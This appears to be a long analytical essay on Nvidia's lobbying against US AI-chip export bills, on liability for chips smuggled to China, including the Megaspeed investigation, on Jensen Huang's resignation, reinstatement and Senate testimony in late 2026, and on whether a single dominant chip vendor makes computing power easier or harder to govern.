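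The score also depends on which proposals a researcher counts. Nvidia may have talked legislators out of ideas that never became bills, and there would be no record of those victories. It may also have won changes to the details of bills. The sponsors of the Chip Security Act, for example, had loosened its requirements by June 2026 after hearing from the industry. A researcher who recorded only whether the bill passed would score Nvidia at zero, even though the industry had made the bill much easier to comply with.

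Researchers try to fill the gap by tracing a decision step by step and by interviewing people who took part. Both methods have limits here. Judging by the timing of events on 3 December 2025, Huang's visit that day probably did not cause the GAIN AI Act's removal, but Nvidia's earlier lobbying could still have contributed. The people CBS interviewed may be right about Teter's power, but officials who lose an argument often find it easier to blame a lobbyist than to admit their colleagues disagreed.

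Comparing 2025 with 2026 gives the best evidence that Nvidia's lobbying was not enough to decide the outcome of the chip bills. Nvidia spent about $1.5 million in the quarter when the GAIN AI Act failed, and a broadly similar amount in each of the next two quarters, as the 2026 bills advanced. It made the same kind of argument to many of the same people in both years, but it did less well in 2026.

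The clearest difference is that the White House actively opposed the GAIN AI Act, whereas by late 2026 Trump had reportedly approved curbs that his Commerce Secretary was delaying. The scandal over smuggled chips in the autumn of 2026 also changed votes, but it came too late to explain the Foreign Affairs Committee's unanimous vote in March or Banks's success in getting his bill into the Senate text in July. The decision to let China have the H200 probably explains some of that earlier support. Once Trump had approved the sales, legislators who wanted to keep good chips from China could no longer leave the matter to the executive branch. Nvidia's success with the president may therefore have helped produce the bills the company was fighting a year later.

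Two years of evidence suggest that Nvidia's lobbying in Congress works best when the president already wants the same result, though that is a very small sample and several things changed at once. On its own, the lobbying may have shortened the Blackwell ban and softened the Chip Security Act, but by early December 2026 it had not kept either out of the defence bill.

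## 2023 to 2026: who answers for chips that reach forbidden buyers

The chip bills gained support in late 2026 partly because legislators believed China was getting Nvidia chips illegally. On 3 December Huang agreed before the Senate Banking Committee that it was getting some: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said Nvidia had complied with US export controls. Both statements could be true, because the law puts most of the liability on whoever makes the forbidden shipment, and a smuggled chip may have changed hands several times since it left Nvidia.

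### What an exporter has to know

A company that ships a listed chip to China without a licence is liable even if it made an honest mistake. If it sells to a permitted country and someone else then sends the chip to China, its liability depends on its "knowledge", which includes being aware that a violation is highly probable. That definition dates from 1996, but according to Morgan Lewis, the $140 million settlement of July 2025 was the first to base a penalty on it.

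In May 2025 BIS published eleven new warning signs for sales of AI chips, including these:

- The buyer will not say where it will install the chips, or where its headquarters or parent company is.
- The data centre cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space to run them.
- A cloud company cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

An exporter can check the second sign with simple arithmetic. A data centre with ten thousand H100s needs about 14 megawatts, so the exporter has reason to question an order that size from a buyer with a 5-megawatt site. The third sign is harder to check, because a Chinese user can rent through a company registered somewhere else.

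BIS also recommended seven checks on customers. Skipping one does not in itself break the law, but an exporter that notices a warning sign and ships without investigating it gives BIS evidence of knowledge. Morgan Lewis warns that a buyer's signed promise cannot by itself outweigh other signs of a violation.

General Prohibition 10, which BIS also used against Huawei's chips, covers financing, storing and servicing illegally moved goods, so it applies even to companies that never export anything. Nvidia would break this rule, for example, if it repaired a server that it knew smugglers had taken to China.

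### How liability thins along the chain

Suppose Nvidia sells a thousand chips to an American server maker, which sells the servers to a neocloud in Singapore. The neocloud resells them to a trader, who ships them to Shenzhen. The trader has sent listed goods to China without a licence and is liable regardless of what it knew, although a criminal conviction requires proof that it acted wilfully. The neocloud is liable if it knew, or had reason to know, what the trader would do. The server maker may have seen only a plausible order from a real data centre company, and Nvidia may have seen only the server maker's order.

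Huang described much the same chain to the senators, saying the smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer" (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

Each company in the chain can collect a signed assurance from the next, and none has much reason to look further. The broad definition of knowledge is meant to stop companies from deliberately staying ignorant, but it works only if they see warning signs, and a company that asks its customers fewer questions will usually see fewer of them.

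Until November 2026, exporters could send AI chips to Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, so the first clear offence often came late in the supply chain. Under a rule BIS issued that month, an exporter that ships to either country without a required licence is liable regardless of what it knew about the customer, so the first clear offence can now come much earlier.

### Renting instead of shipping

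When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the chips stay where they are, so for years BIS could object only in special cases. In May 2025 it warned data centre operators abroad that training models for Chinese customers could break the rules if the operators knew the work would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but ordinary Chinese AI developers could still rent chips.

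BIS tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is odd for an agency to say about its own rule. The announcement is consistent with the report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been holding up curbs on Nvidia.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. The analysis by Morrison Foerster shows that BIS anticipated several ways around the limit:

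- Data centres that are networked to work as one count as a single site.
- A customer based in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.
- The rule covers later resales and changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for permitted customers and then switch to Chinese ones.
- Building an American chip into a foreign server does not exempt it.

The limit is fairly strict, at less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each small buyer import per year without a licence.

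Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that wants to expand, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

The rule also depends on what the exporter knows, and tenants can hide who owns them. In the rule, BIS made claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. Congress could settle some of the doubt about BIS's authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

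### Estimates of the scale

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Nvidia's sales records show the first buyer but may not show where a chip ended up, so researchers have to estimate how many were smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, well below the roughly 1.1 million implied by the figure from Nanos and colleagues. The higher figure falls within Epoch AI's 90% range, but the top of that range is more than five times the bottom, so widely different estimates would also fit.

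A much larger claim comes from Culper Research, a short seller, which makes money if Nvidia's shares fall. A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee quotes its allegation that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal year 2026, through illegal diversion and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Nvidia's total revenue that year was about $200 billion, most of it from computing, so a fifth would be at least $30 billion. That would buy between 1.2 million and 1.8 million H100-equivalents, depending on the mix of chips:

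$30 billion ÷ $25,000 per H100 = 1.2 million

$30 billion ÷ $3 million per Blackwell rack × 72 chips × 2.5 ≈ 1.8 million

Culper's figure is two to three times Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. Culper may be wrong, but its figure apparently also includes chips that stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese customers from there, which was mostly legal at the time.

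Prices give some indirect evidence that enforcement matters. A server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost roughly $1 million on China's grey market by June 2026, nearly double the American list price, according to The Next Web (2026), which attributed the rise to a crackdown on smuggling. The high price suggests that smuggled chips are scarce, but it also means that anyone who gets a server through can profit by several hundred thousand dollars.

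### The prosecutions

The US Justice Department announced on 8 December 2025 that it had broken up a network accused of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. At $25,000 each, $160 million would buy 6,400 chips, about 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

On the same day, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The two decisions did not conflict legally, since the crime was exporting without a licence. But prosecutors have a harder time persuading a judge that a smuggler has done grave harm when the government is about to license the same chip for the same country.

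The next big American case involved one of Nvidia's own customers, the server maker Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the company for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). If prosecutors prove the charge, at least one diversion began with someone at a direct customer, and Huang's phrase "customers' customers' customer" would not describe it.

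Taiwan opened its first criminal case over AI chip smuggling in May 2026. Investigators searched 12 locations and sought to detain three people they accused of using forged documents to send Nvidia servers to mainland China. Neither that accusation nor the one against Supermicro's co-founder shows that Nvidia knew of any smuggling.

### Megaspeed

The case that did most to bring Jensen Huang before Congress concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Its chief executive until August 2025 was Alice Huang, with whom Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair.

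The US Commerce and Justice Departments disclosed in November 2026 that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, when they noticed "suspicious activity". According to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, Singapore opened its own investigation into possible false declarations about server purchases in February 2025, American investigators asked Nvidia in May for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. American officials visited Megaspeed that month with Singapore police, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department later took over with a criminal investigation.

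Huang gave the senators a different reason for the ban. He said Nvidia had been inspecting its shipments to Megaspeed, and that chips often sit in boxes for weeks or months before a data centre installs them. According to AP, he testified that Nvidia came to believe Megaspeed did not want every box inspected. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang's account and the government's could both be true, but the dates suggest that the request for records may have prompted or at least hastened the ban.

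On 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's own ban, BIS moved to add Megaspeed to the Entity List (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including several Megaspeed affiliates, and will apply a presumption of denial to any licence to supply them. The listing binds independent resellers, which Nvidia's ban did not because it was a company policy. Any supplier that now sends controlled American goods to Megaspeed without a licence is liable, regardless of what it knew.

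BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not state that any diversion had happened. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). Earlier in the month, it had promised to cooperate with the American authorities (AP's *Company linked to Nvidia CEO affair pledges cooperation*, 2026).

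| Claim about Megaspeed | Basis | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips | AP's reporting | Reported, without an exact total |
| It blocked some of Nvidia's inspections | Huang's sworn testimony | One side's account |
| It poses a significant risk of diversion | BIS's Entity List decision | Official judgement about risk |
| It planned to send nearly $12 billion of chips to Chinese companies | Press reports | Alleged |
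| It smuggled chips into China | Subject of the criminal investigation | Unproven, and Megaspeed denies it |

The reported $12 billion plan, if real, would buy 288,000 chips at the usual price of a Blackwell rack, with as much processing power as about 730,000 H100s. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the processing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. But the plan doesn't show that any chips were delivered, and Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled its chips, though it was still looking into the matter.

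### From "no evidence" to an admission

In May 2025 Huang said publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That month, Nvidia also dismissed Anthropic's smuggling examples as "tall tales", and American investigators asked Nvidia for Megaspeed's records. A month later, Nvidia had enough doubts about Megaspeed to drop it as a customer, even though its business was worth billions.

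The ban means that Nvidia could hardly have repeated Huang's statement in good faith after June 2025 without qualifying it heavily. It does not prove that the statement was false when he made it, because doubts about a customer are not evidence that it smuggled anything. The June 2026 Senate letter cited the remark alongside the recent indictments and questioned whether Nvidia's board was overseeing export compliance properly.

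At the December hearing, Huang acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's advanced chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren had just accused him of having "repeatedly lied" to the public and investors (Hendrix). The published evidence does not establish what Huang knew when he made his earlier statements, which Warren would need to show to prove that he lied.

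The admission has limited legal effect, because knowing that smuggling happens is different from knowing that a particular buyer will smuggle. But if Nvidia ignores a warning sign in a later sale, it will now find that harder to explain.

### The measures of 30 November 2026

Nvidia had announced new compliance measures three days before the hearing. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, and Stepansky (2026), in *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*, describe the main ones:

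- Neoclouds based outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's tracking software, for identity and location checks.
- Nvidia will apply BIS's remote access rule to data centres worldwide.
- It will continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are still there.
- A new team will test the national security risks of its products, services and customers.
- It supports action by Congress to limit which chips go to countries of concern and in what quantities, and to write the remote access rule into law.

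A new compliance chief will report to both Huang and the board (Stanciuc). Reporting to the board matters because a compliance officer who answers only to the chief executive has to ask the person responsible for sales to turn down business.

Some of these commitments are only promises to obey the law. BIS's limit on Chinese tenants already applies to data centres everywhere, so Nvidia had little choice about applying it worldwide. Post-shipment checks were not new either, and Megaspeed had been able to obstruct them.

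The software requirement goes further than the law, but it is unclear whether the tool identifies users or chips. Stepansky says it verifies the identity and location of the chips' users, while Martin says it verifies those of "customer products", which would mean the chips. Checking the chip can help catch a smuggler, but only checking the user can reveal a Chinese tenant behind a Singapore company. Nvidia says the tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if all were Blackwells, they would have only about 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to produce in 2026.

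Faisal, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, the company has changed its position a good deal since February, when it was resisting "know your customer" conditions on its H200 licences for China, according to *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026). It had also tightened tracking in Southeast Asia before November, when cloud providers reportedly had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

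### Whether the seller should be responsible

The main argument for making Nvidia responsible is that it knows what a normal order looks like, which companies can build a large data centre and who has suddenly started buying. It also loses little revenue by refusing a doubtful customer while chips are scarce, because another buyer is waiting. A regulator would find it much easier to supervise one chip designer than thousands of traders.

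On the other hand, Nvidia does not own a chip after selling it and has no right to search other people's warehouses. Manufacturers do not usually answer for crimes that later owners commit with their products. A rule that punished Nvidia for every smuggled chip, however careful the company had been, would give it a reason to stop selling to whole regions.

Nvidia can write conditions into its sales, so the point about ownership is weaker than it sounds. It can reportedly take chips back if a neocloud's data centre falls behind schedule. If it can do that, it could also demand the right to open boxes and require server makers to pass that condition on to their customers. Huang told the senators that the supply chain was too complicated to track, but Nvidia has had a lot of influence over how it works.

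Banks are a possible model, since they must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and supervisors check that they do. BIS's guidance is that chip exporters and data centres should ask their customers similar questions, but no comparable system supports this. Morgan Lewis notes that data centres "are not the police, nor are they even financial institutions", and expects many of their judgements about risk to be wrong. The Chip Security Act would move exporters closer to the banking model by requiring them to report chips that may have been diverted.

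A sensible division of responsibility would give each company the checks it is best placed to make. Nvidia and the server makers can judge whether an order fits the buyer's data centre and whether the chips arrived there, while the neocloud can find out who its tenants are. BIS would still have to audit them all, since they all earn more by selling more.

Stricter checks burden honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He supported the aim but worried about "vilifying an entire region". Nvidia also learns a great deal from customer lists about the businesses of companies that depend on it for chips. If Nvidia refuses to supply one of them by mistake, or for commercial reasons that it presents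 as security, that company has few other suppliers.

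## November and December 2026: Huang's resignation, his return and the hearings

Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026, after the press reported that he had had an affair with Alice Huang, the former chief executive of Megaspeed. The board reinstated him 11 days later at President Trump's urging. The reports matter to chip policy because Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer under investigation by American officials, and the administration vouched for Huang before the investigation ended.

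### The first report and the resignation

On 29 October the New York Times reported that a Chinese spying operation had targeted Huang. It said US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, who is not related to him, was passing information to Beijing. China's foreign ministry called the claim "entirely baseless vilification and smearing", according to The New Indian Express' *AI and spies* (2026).

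In his written statement to the Senate, Huang denied ever giving her confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy. He also said the government had never given him a defensive briefing about her, a warning that a foreign service might be using her to reach him. If that is true, officials who had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 did not warn the head of its main supplier. They may have feared that a warning would reach her.

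Huang testified that his affair with the head of Megaspeed lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. Nvidia sold chips to Megaspeed until June 2025, so the affair overlapped with the sales for about half a year. Huang did not tell the board about the relationship.

On 9 November Nvidia's board announced an investigation. The company's shares fell by as much as 8% that day, cutting around $300 billion from its market value. Huang resigned three days later. The board made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive and appointed Harvey Jones, a technology investor, as Nvidia's first chair. Trump, who had called Huang "brilliant" in October, suggested that Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, should take over.

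The next day, the Senate Banking Committee asked Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify or face subpoenas, as Pringle (2026) reported in *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*.

On 17 November Huang wrote on X that he "would be honored" to return. Hours later Jones told investors that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nvidia chair closes the door on Jensen Huang comeback*). Jones said Huang had resigned after disclosing behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. The directors may have been less united than Jones's statement suggested, since *‘We’ve got this’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Semafor report that three of them still backed Huang.

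None of the eight analysts on the call asked about Megaspeed or Singapore. Lichtenberg points out that Nvidia had attributed $10.2 billion of sales, 22% of its revenue, to customers billed in Singapore in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Nvidia said at the time that over 99% of the controlled data centre products in that figure were for customers based in the United States. The next quarter it began reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters and no longer listed Singapore. Headquarters are probably a better guide to who is buying than billing addresses, but neither shows where the chips went.

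### How Trump and Vance helped to bring him back

Trump's support for Huang's return grew over a week. On 16 November he told reporters that he "would not mind" it and did not know that Alice Huang was a spy. On 20 November he said he wanted Huang to "make a big apology and go back", and that he had discussed him with China's president, Xi Jinping. On 22 November he publicly urged the board to act. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that Trump also telephoned a board meeting to argue for Huang.

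Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while Huang was out of the job. He said Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

The board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang. In its announcement, Nvidia said the directors had received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and were confident, "based on that input", that his return posed no risk to national security. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, said Trump was "totally involved".

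Elon Musk and some of Nvidia's investors had also pressed for Huang's return, and a petition for it drew more than 180,000 signatures, according to AsiaOne's *Huang returns as Nvidia CEO after Trump intervention in abrupt board reversal* (2026). Some Chinese customers had cancelled or hesitated over orders after Huang left. The company was also badly prepared to run without him, because it had no clear succession plan and as many as 60 people reported directly to him. In 2023, OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman within days under pressure from employees, without a president intervening, so Nvidia's directors might have changed their minds without Trump.

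But only the government, not investors or employees, could tell the board whether Huang was a security risk, and the board relied on its answer. Trump's intervention therefore probably decided the timing, and perhaps the result.

### What the assurances were worth

Trump told CNBC that the board "did ask for assurance on the national security threat" and that his administration gave it, "at least with everything we know". In *Trump's 'assurance' to Nvidia's board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026), Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, says the assurance was probably one of the deciding factors. Directors can be personally liable if they fail to oversee a company or go along with securities fraud, and keeping Huang in early November would have exposed them to that risk. Once they had the government's assurance, they could argue that they had made an informed decision.

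That is useful protection, but a president's opinion does not bind a court hearing a shareholder's claim, and Nvidia already faces a lawsuit that accuses it of concealing Huang's relationship with Alice Huang. Nvidia did not say which officials had given the assurances or what information they had relied on.

Investigators were also still at work. Ma (2026), in *Nvidia stock soars 30% on Jensen Huang's return as CEO*, described these inquiries on the day of his return:

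| Investigator | Subject |
|---|---|
| Justice Department | Whether entities linked to Alice Huang helped smuggle Supermicro products into China |
| FBI, according to Trump | Huang's relationship with Alice Huang and any ties to Chinese intelligence |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Whether Nvidia misled investors about chips reaching China |
| California attorney general | Whether Nvidia or Huang enabled China to obtain chips or confidential information, or misled investors about the risk |
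| Congress | Chinese access to advanced chips |
| Nvidia's independent directors | Whether foreign intelligence services targeted Huang |

According to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, Trump also said the attorney general had confirmed that officials knew of no evidence that Huang had broken the law. On 3 December, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

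How much this clears them depends on how thoroughly investigators have looked. Huang testified that he could not recall anyone in the federal government questioning him about chip smuggling and that, to his knowledge, law enforcement had not asked him to preserve or hand over records. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked how this fitted with Trump's confidence that nobody had broken the law. In May 2025, American investigators had asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, but they had apparently not interviewed Huang.

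The assurances also confused obeying the law with posing no security risk. A foreign service can learn a great deal from a law-abiding person who doesn't know he is talking to it. On 22 November, the day before the board's announcement, the New York Times reported that Alice Huang had been in contact with an official of China's main spy agency from the spring of 2025 until the autumn of 2026. If the report is right, the contact overlapped with the affair. The report does not show that Huang told her anything sensitive, but a lack of evidence that he committed a crime would not settle whether she had learned anything from him.

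### Trump's shares and a rise of nearly $1 trillion

Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on 23 November, which added nearly $1 trillion to the company's market value, according to China Money Network. Trump owns between $11 million and $55 million of the stock, by Reuters' reading of his financial disclosures. If he held that much before the rise, his gain in millions of dollars was between:

11 × 0.315 ≈ 3.5

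55 × 0.315 ≈ 17.3

CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock* puts Trump's Nvidia holding at tens of millions of dollars, which would make the lower figure too small. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump of "putting his own financial interests" before national security.

The White House replied that outside financial institutions manage Trump's portfolio independently, and that neither he nor his family can direct its investments. This addresses the suspicion that he times his trades around his own decisions, but not Schumer's charge, because Trump can gain from a decision without trading and can see what he owns in his own disclosures. The president is exempt from the criminal law that bars federal officials from acting on matters that affect their own investments.

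Trump had stronger motives than the money, though. American share indexes had fallen into a correction the week before, a drop of at least 10% from a recent peak, partly because of Nvidia's troubles. Any president would have worried about that. Trump had also just suggested replacing Huang with Cook, which doesn't fit a plan to protect his own shares by restoring Huang. The shares may not have affected his decision, but nobody outside the White House can verify that, and any later decision that favours Nvidia will raise the same doubt.

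The share price probably rose partly because investors valued Huang's skill as a manager. But they also learned from the same announcement that the president supported Nvidia and that the government saw no security risk in its leadership. These effects can't be separated using the share price, so the size of the rise doesn't measure the value investors put on Huang, though it is often taken to.

In *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang*, Osmonbekov (2026) groups the episode with Trump's interventions at Intel and U.S. Steel, and quotes an expert who calls the pattern "chaotic state capitalism". In August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, then changed his mind and had the government take a stake in the company. The government took no shares in Nvidia, but Huang partly owes Trump his job and may therefore be slower to oppose the White House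 in public.

Trump also took a risk by saying publicly that Huang did nothing wrong, because an official who finds otherwise would be contradicting him. The government still acted against Nvidia's customers. On the day Huang returned, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List and, according to China Money Network, the government blacklisted Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Alibaba called the diversion allegations against the subsidiary "erroneous". Acting against Nvidia itself would be a harder test of the officials' independence.

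### What Huang told Congress

House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later he spent nearly four hours in public before the Senate Banking Committee, where he set out three principles:

1. The world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology.
2. America should always have the most advanced chips first, and be able to get more of them than any other country.
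3. Open models are important to America's freedom to innovate, and help researchers examine and improve AI's safety.

The second principle is close to the aim of the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia fought in 2025. Nvidia can accept a principle more easily than a law because the company judges its own compliance.

Huang said he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. That is true, but few people had asked Nvidia to stop smuggling alone, and the senators mostly wanted to know whether it had done its part.

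Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how Nvidia oversees the companies that rent out its chips, including to users who may have links to China's military. Huang said the difficulty was that these users were "not my customers". That was a weak answer, because Nvidia had reportedly just begun requiring neoclouds to name their customers before it would allocate chips.

Warren asked whether Nvidia's applications for export licences had accurately described the risk of Chinese military use. According to Mollman, Huang replied that the company had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology. These questions could prove more serious for Nvidia than the smuggling itself, because the applications are the company's own statements and it is an offence to mislead BIS in them. However, it is hard to prove that a prediction about what an army will do is false.

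Huang also wrote that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". As a general statement, this is hard to believe, because Nvidia had been designing chips around American export rules for four years and, by Trump's account, Huang had bargained with him over the government's share of H20 sales. It is more plausible if Huang meant only that he had not expected foreign intelligence services to take an interest in him.

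### The attacks from both parties

Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, asked whether "supposedly American companies" could handle such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's transcript. He told Nvidia to preserve all its records on the matter and said Huang could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew". Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, called Huang's support for selling older chips abroad "totally unacceptable". Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say", and wanted to subpoena Nvidia's directors to find out what they had known.

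Warren aimed as much at the government as at Huang, and asked why it had let him put profit ahead of national security.

Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, then complained that Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had recently indicated he would not attend a hearing on 17 December, and moved to authorise a subpoena in case he stayed away. The committee approved the motion by voice vote. A White House official had said the day before that Lutnick would testify, according to CBS News' *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee*, and Lutnick wrote on X that he would be there.

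### Whether Congress and the White House now disagree about Nvidia

Congress and Trump disagree about Huang. Trump defended him in Arizona the day after senators from both parties attacked Huang's honesty. The subpoena vote is better evidence of a split than the speeches, because senators risk little by asking tough questions, but a Republican-led committee threatened to compel Lutnick, a member of a Republican president's cabinet, to appear. The vote is still modest evidence, since a voice vote does not record who supported the motion, Tillis is leaving the Senate in January, and the subpoena matters only if Lutnick fails to appear.

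The two sides are closer on chip policy. In the two weeks before the hearing, BIS tightened its rules on remote access and blacklisted Megaspeed. After the hearing, White House spokesman Matthew Middleton said the most advanced chips must go to American companies, "not Chinese shell companies", a position few senators would object to.

They differ more over who should make the final decision. Trump has kept his freedom to loosen controls, and he used it for the H20 and the H200. The chip bills that congressional leaders want in the defence bill would reduce that freedom. Huang's standing with the president therefore helps Nvidia less than it did in 2025, when the White House helped to defeat the GAIN AI Act.

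## Whether one dominant vendor makes computing power easier or harder to govern

In early 2024 Nvidia designed more than 90% of the world's data centre GPUs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry and others, describes such concentration as an advantage for governing AI through computing power. Nvidia has since spent two years contesting the rules on its chips, which makes the advantage less obvious.

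### What a regulator gains from having one vendor

With one main vendor, officials can restrict a chip by sending the company a letter, as they did with the H20. If fifty companies designed AI chips, officials would have to find every comparable product, and Chinese buyers could switch to any that officials had missed.

One company's sales records also show who first bought most AI chips, and even outsiders can learn a good deal from them. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia has disclosed more about its AI chip sales than any other company Epoch AI tracks. Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model, based on revenue and prices, gave 2.54 million, about 15% too few. Google doesn't publish how many chips it makes, so Epoch AI has to estimate the number from the earnings of Broadcom, which supplies them.

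Having one dominant vendor also makes it easier to govern chips through firmware, the built-in software that runs them. Sastry and colleagues describe a scheme in which a small processor on each chip holds a digitally signed licence that a regulator renews periodically. If the licence lapses, the chip slows down or stops. The chip's maker runs the system and sends out changes as firmware updates. One company could bring most of the world's AI chips into such a scheme, whereas twenty vendors would each have to build and secure their own version.

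Finally, a dominant vendor can add a safeguard without losing many customers. In a competitive market, a company that left out an unpopular safeguard would win sales from those that included it. In November 2026, Nvidia made neoclouds outside the United States install its tracking software, which a small chipmaker could hardly have done. Nvidia can also afford the cost, since its profit margin on high-end accelerators is about 75%, about 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026).

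These advantages all make a rule easier to carry out, but they don't make a government more likely to adopt one, and Nvidia's size may make adoption less likely.

### Capture, expertise and structural power

Sastry and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the companies that provide computing power did not seem to use their position for political ends, "though perhaps they will in the future". Nvidia's lobbying spending rose about fourteenfold in 2025.

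The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a dominant company has more reason to lobby. In an industry with many companies, each can hope that the others will pay for the lobbying. A company with most of the market gets most of the benefit, so it has little reason to wait for anyone else.

Regulatory capture means that an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. Only a little of Nvidia's record fits this argument, since the company has mostly asked for fewer rules. The closest example is BIS's May 2025 warning about Huawei's chips, which made buying from a rival risky, but no public evidence shows that Nvidia asked for it.

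The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a demanding test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). A critic must show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry's efforts caused the move. The H20 reversal of July 2025 partly meets this test. Policy moved towards what Nvidia wanted, and Trump's account of bargaining with Huang is evidence of influence. But people still disagree about whether the sales harmed the public, and trade with China may explain the decision as well as Nvidia's influence does. BIS also acted against Nvidia's customers in November 2026, so calling the agency captured would be an overstatement.

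There is clearer evidence that officials depend on Nvidia for technical facts. Few people outside the company know its chips well enough to judge what new firmware could do or how long it would take to write. If Bill Foster's account is right, Nvidia's staff privately called chip tracking feasible while its trade association publicly doubted it, so legislators' views could depend on which one they heard from. If there were several large vendors, officials could ask a competitor. Google, which reportedly tracks its own chips, could already give them a partial second opinion.

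Nvidia also has an unusual amount of what political scientists call structural power, which does not depend on lobbying. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials look after business without being asked, because they need companies to invest and hire. The fall in share prices before Huang's return gave any president a reason to help Nvidia.

This power is weaker when voters pay attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied rules on corporate takeovers in several countries and found that business does best on subjects the public ignores. The smuggling scandal made chip exports front-page news, and Nvidia struggled in Congress. But the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department decide later which location checks are good enough, and few voters will follow that process. Nvidia could lose the vote on location checks and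 still get much of what it wants when officials write the details.

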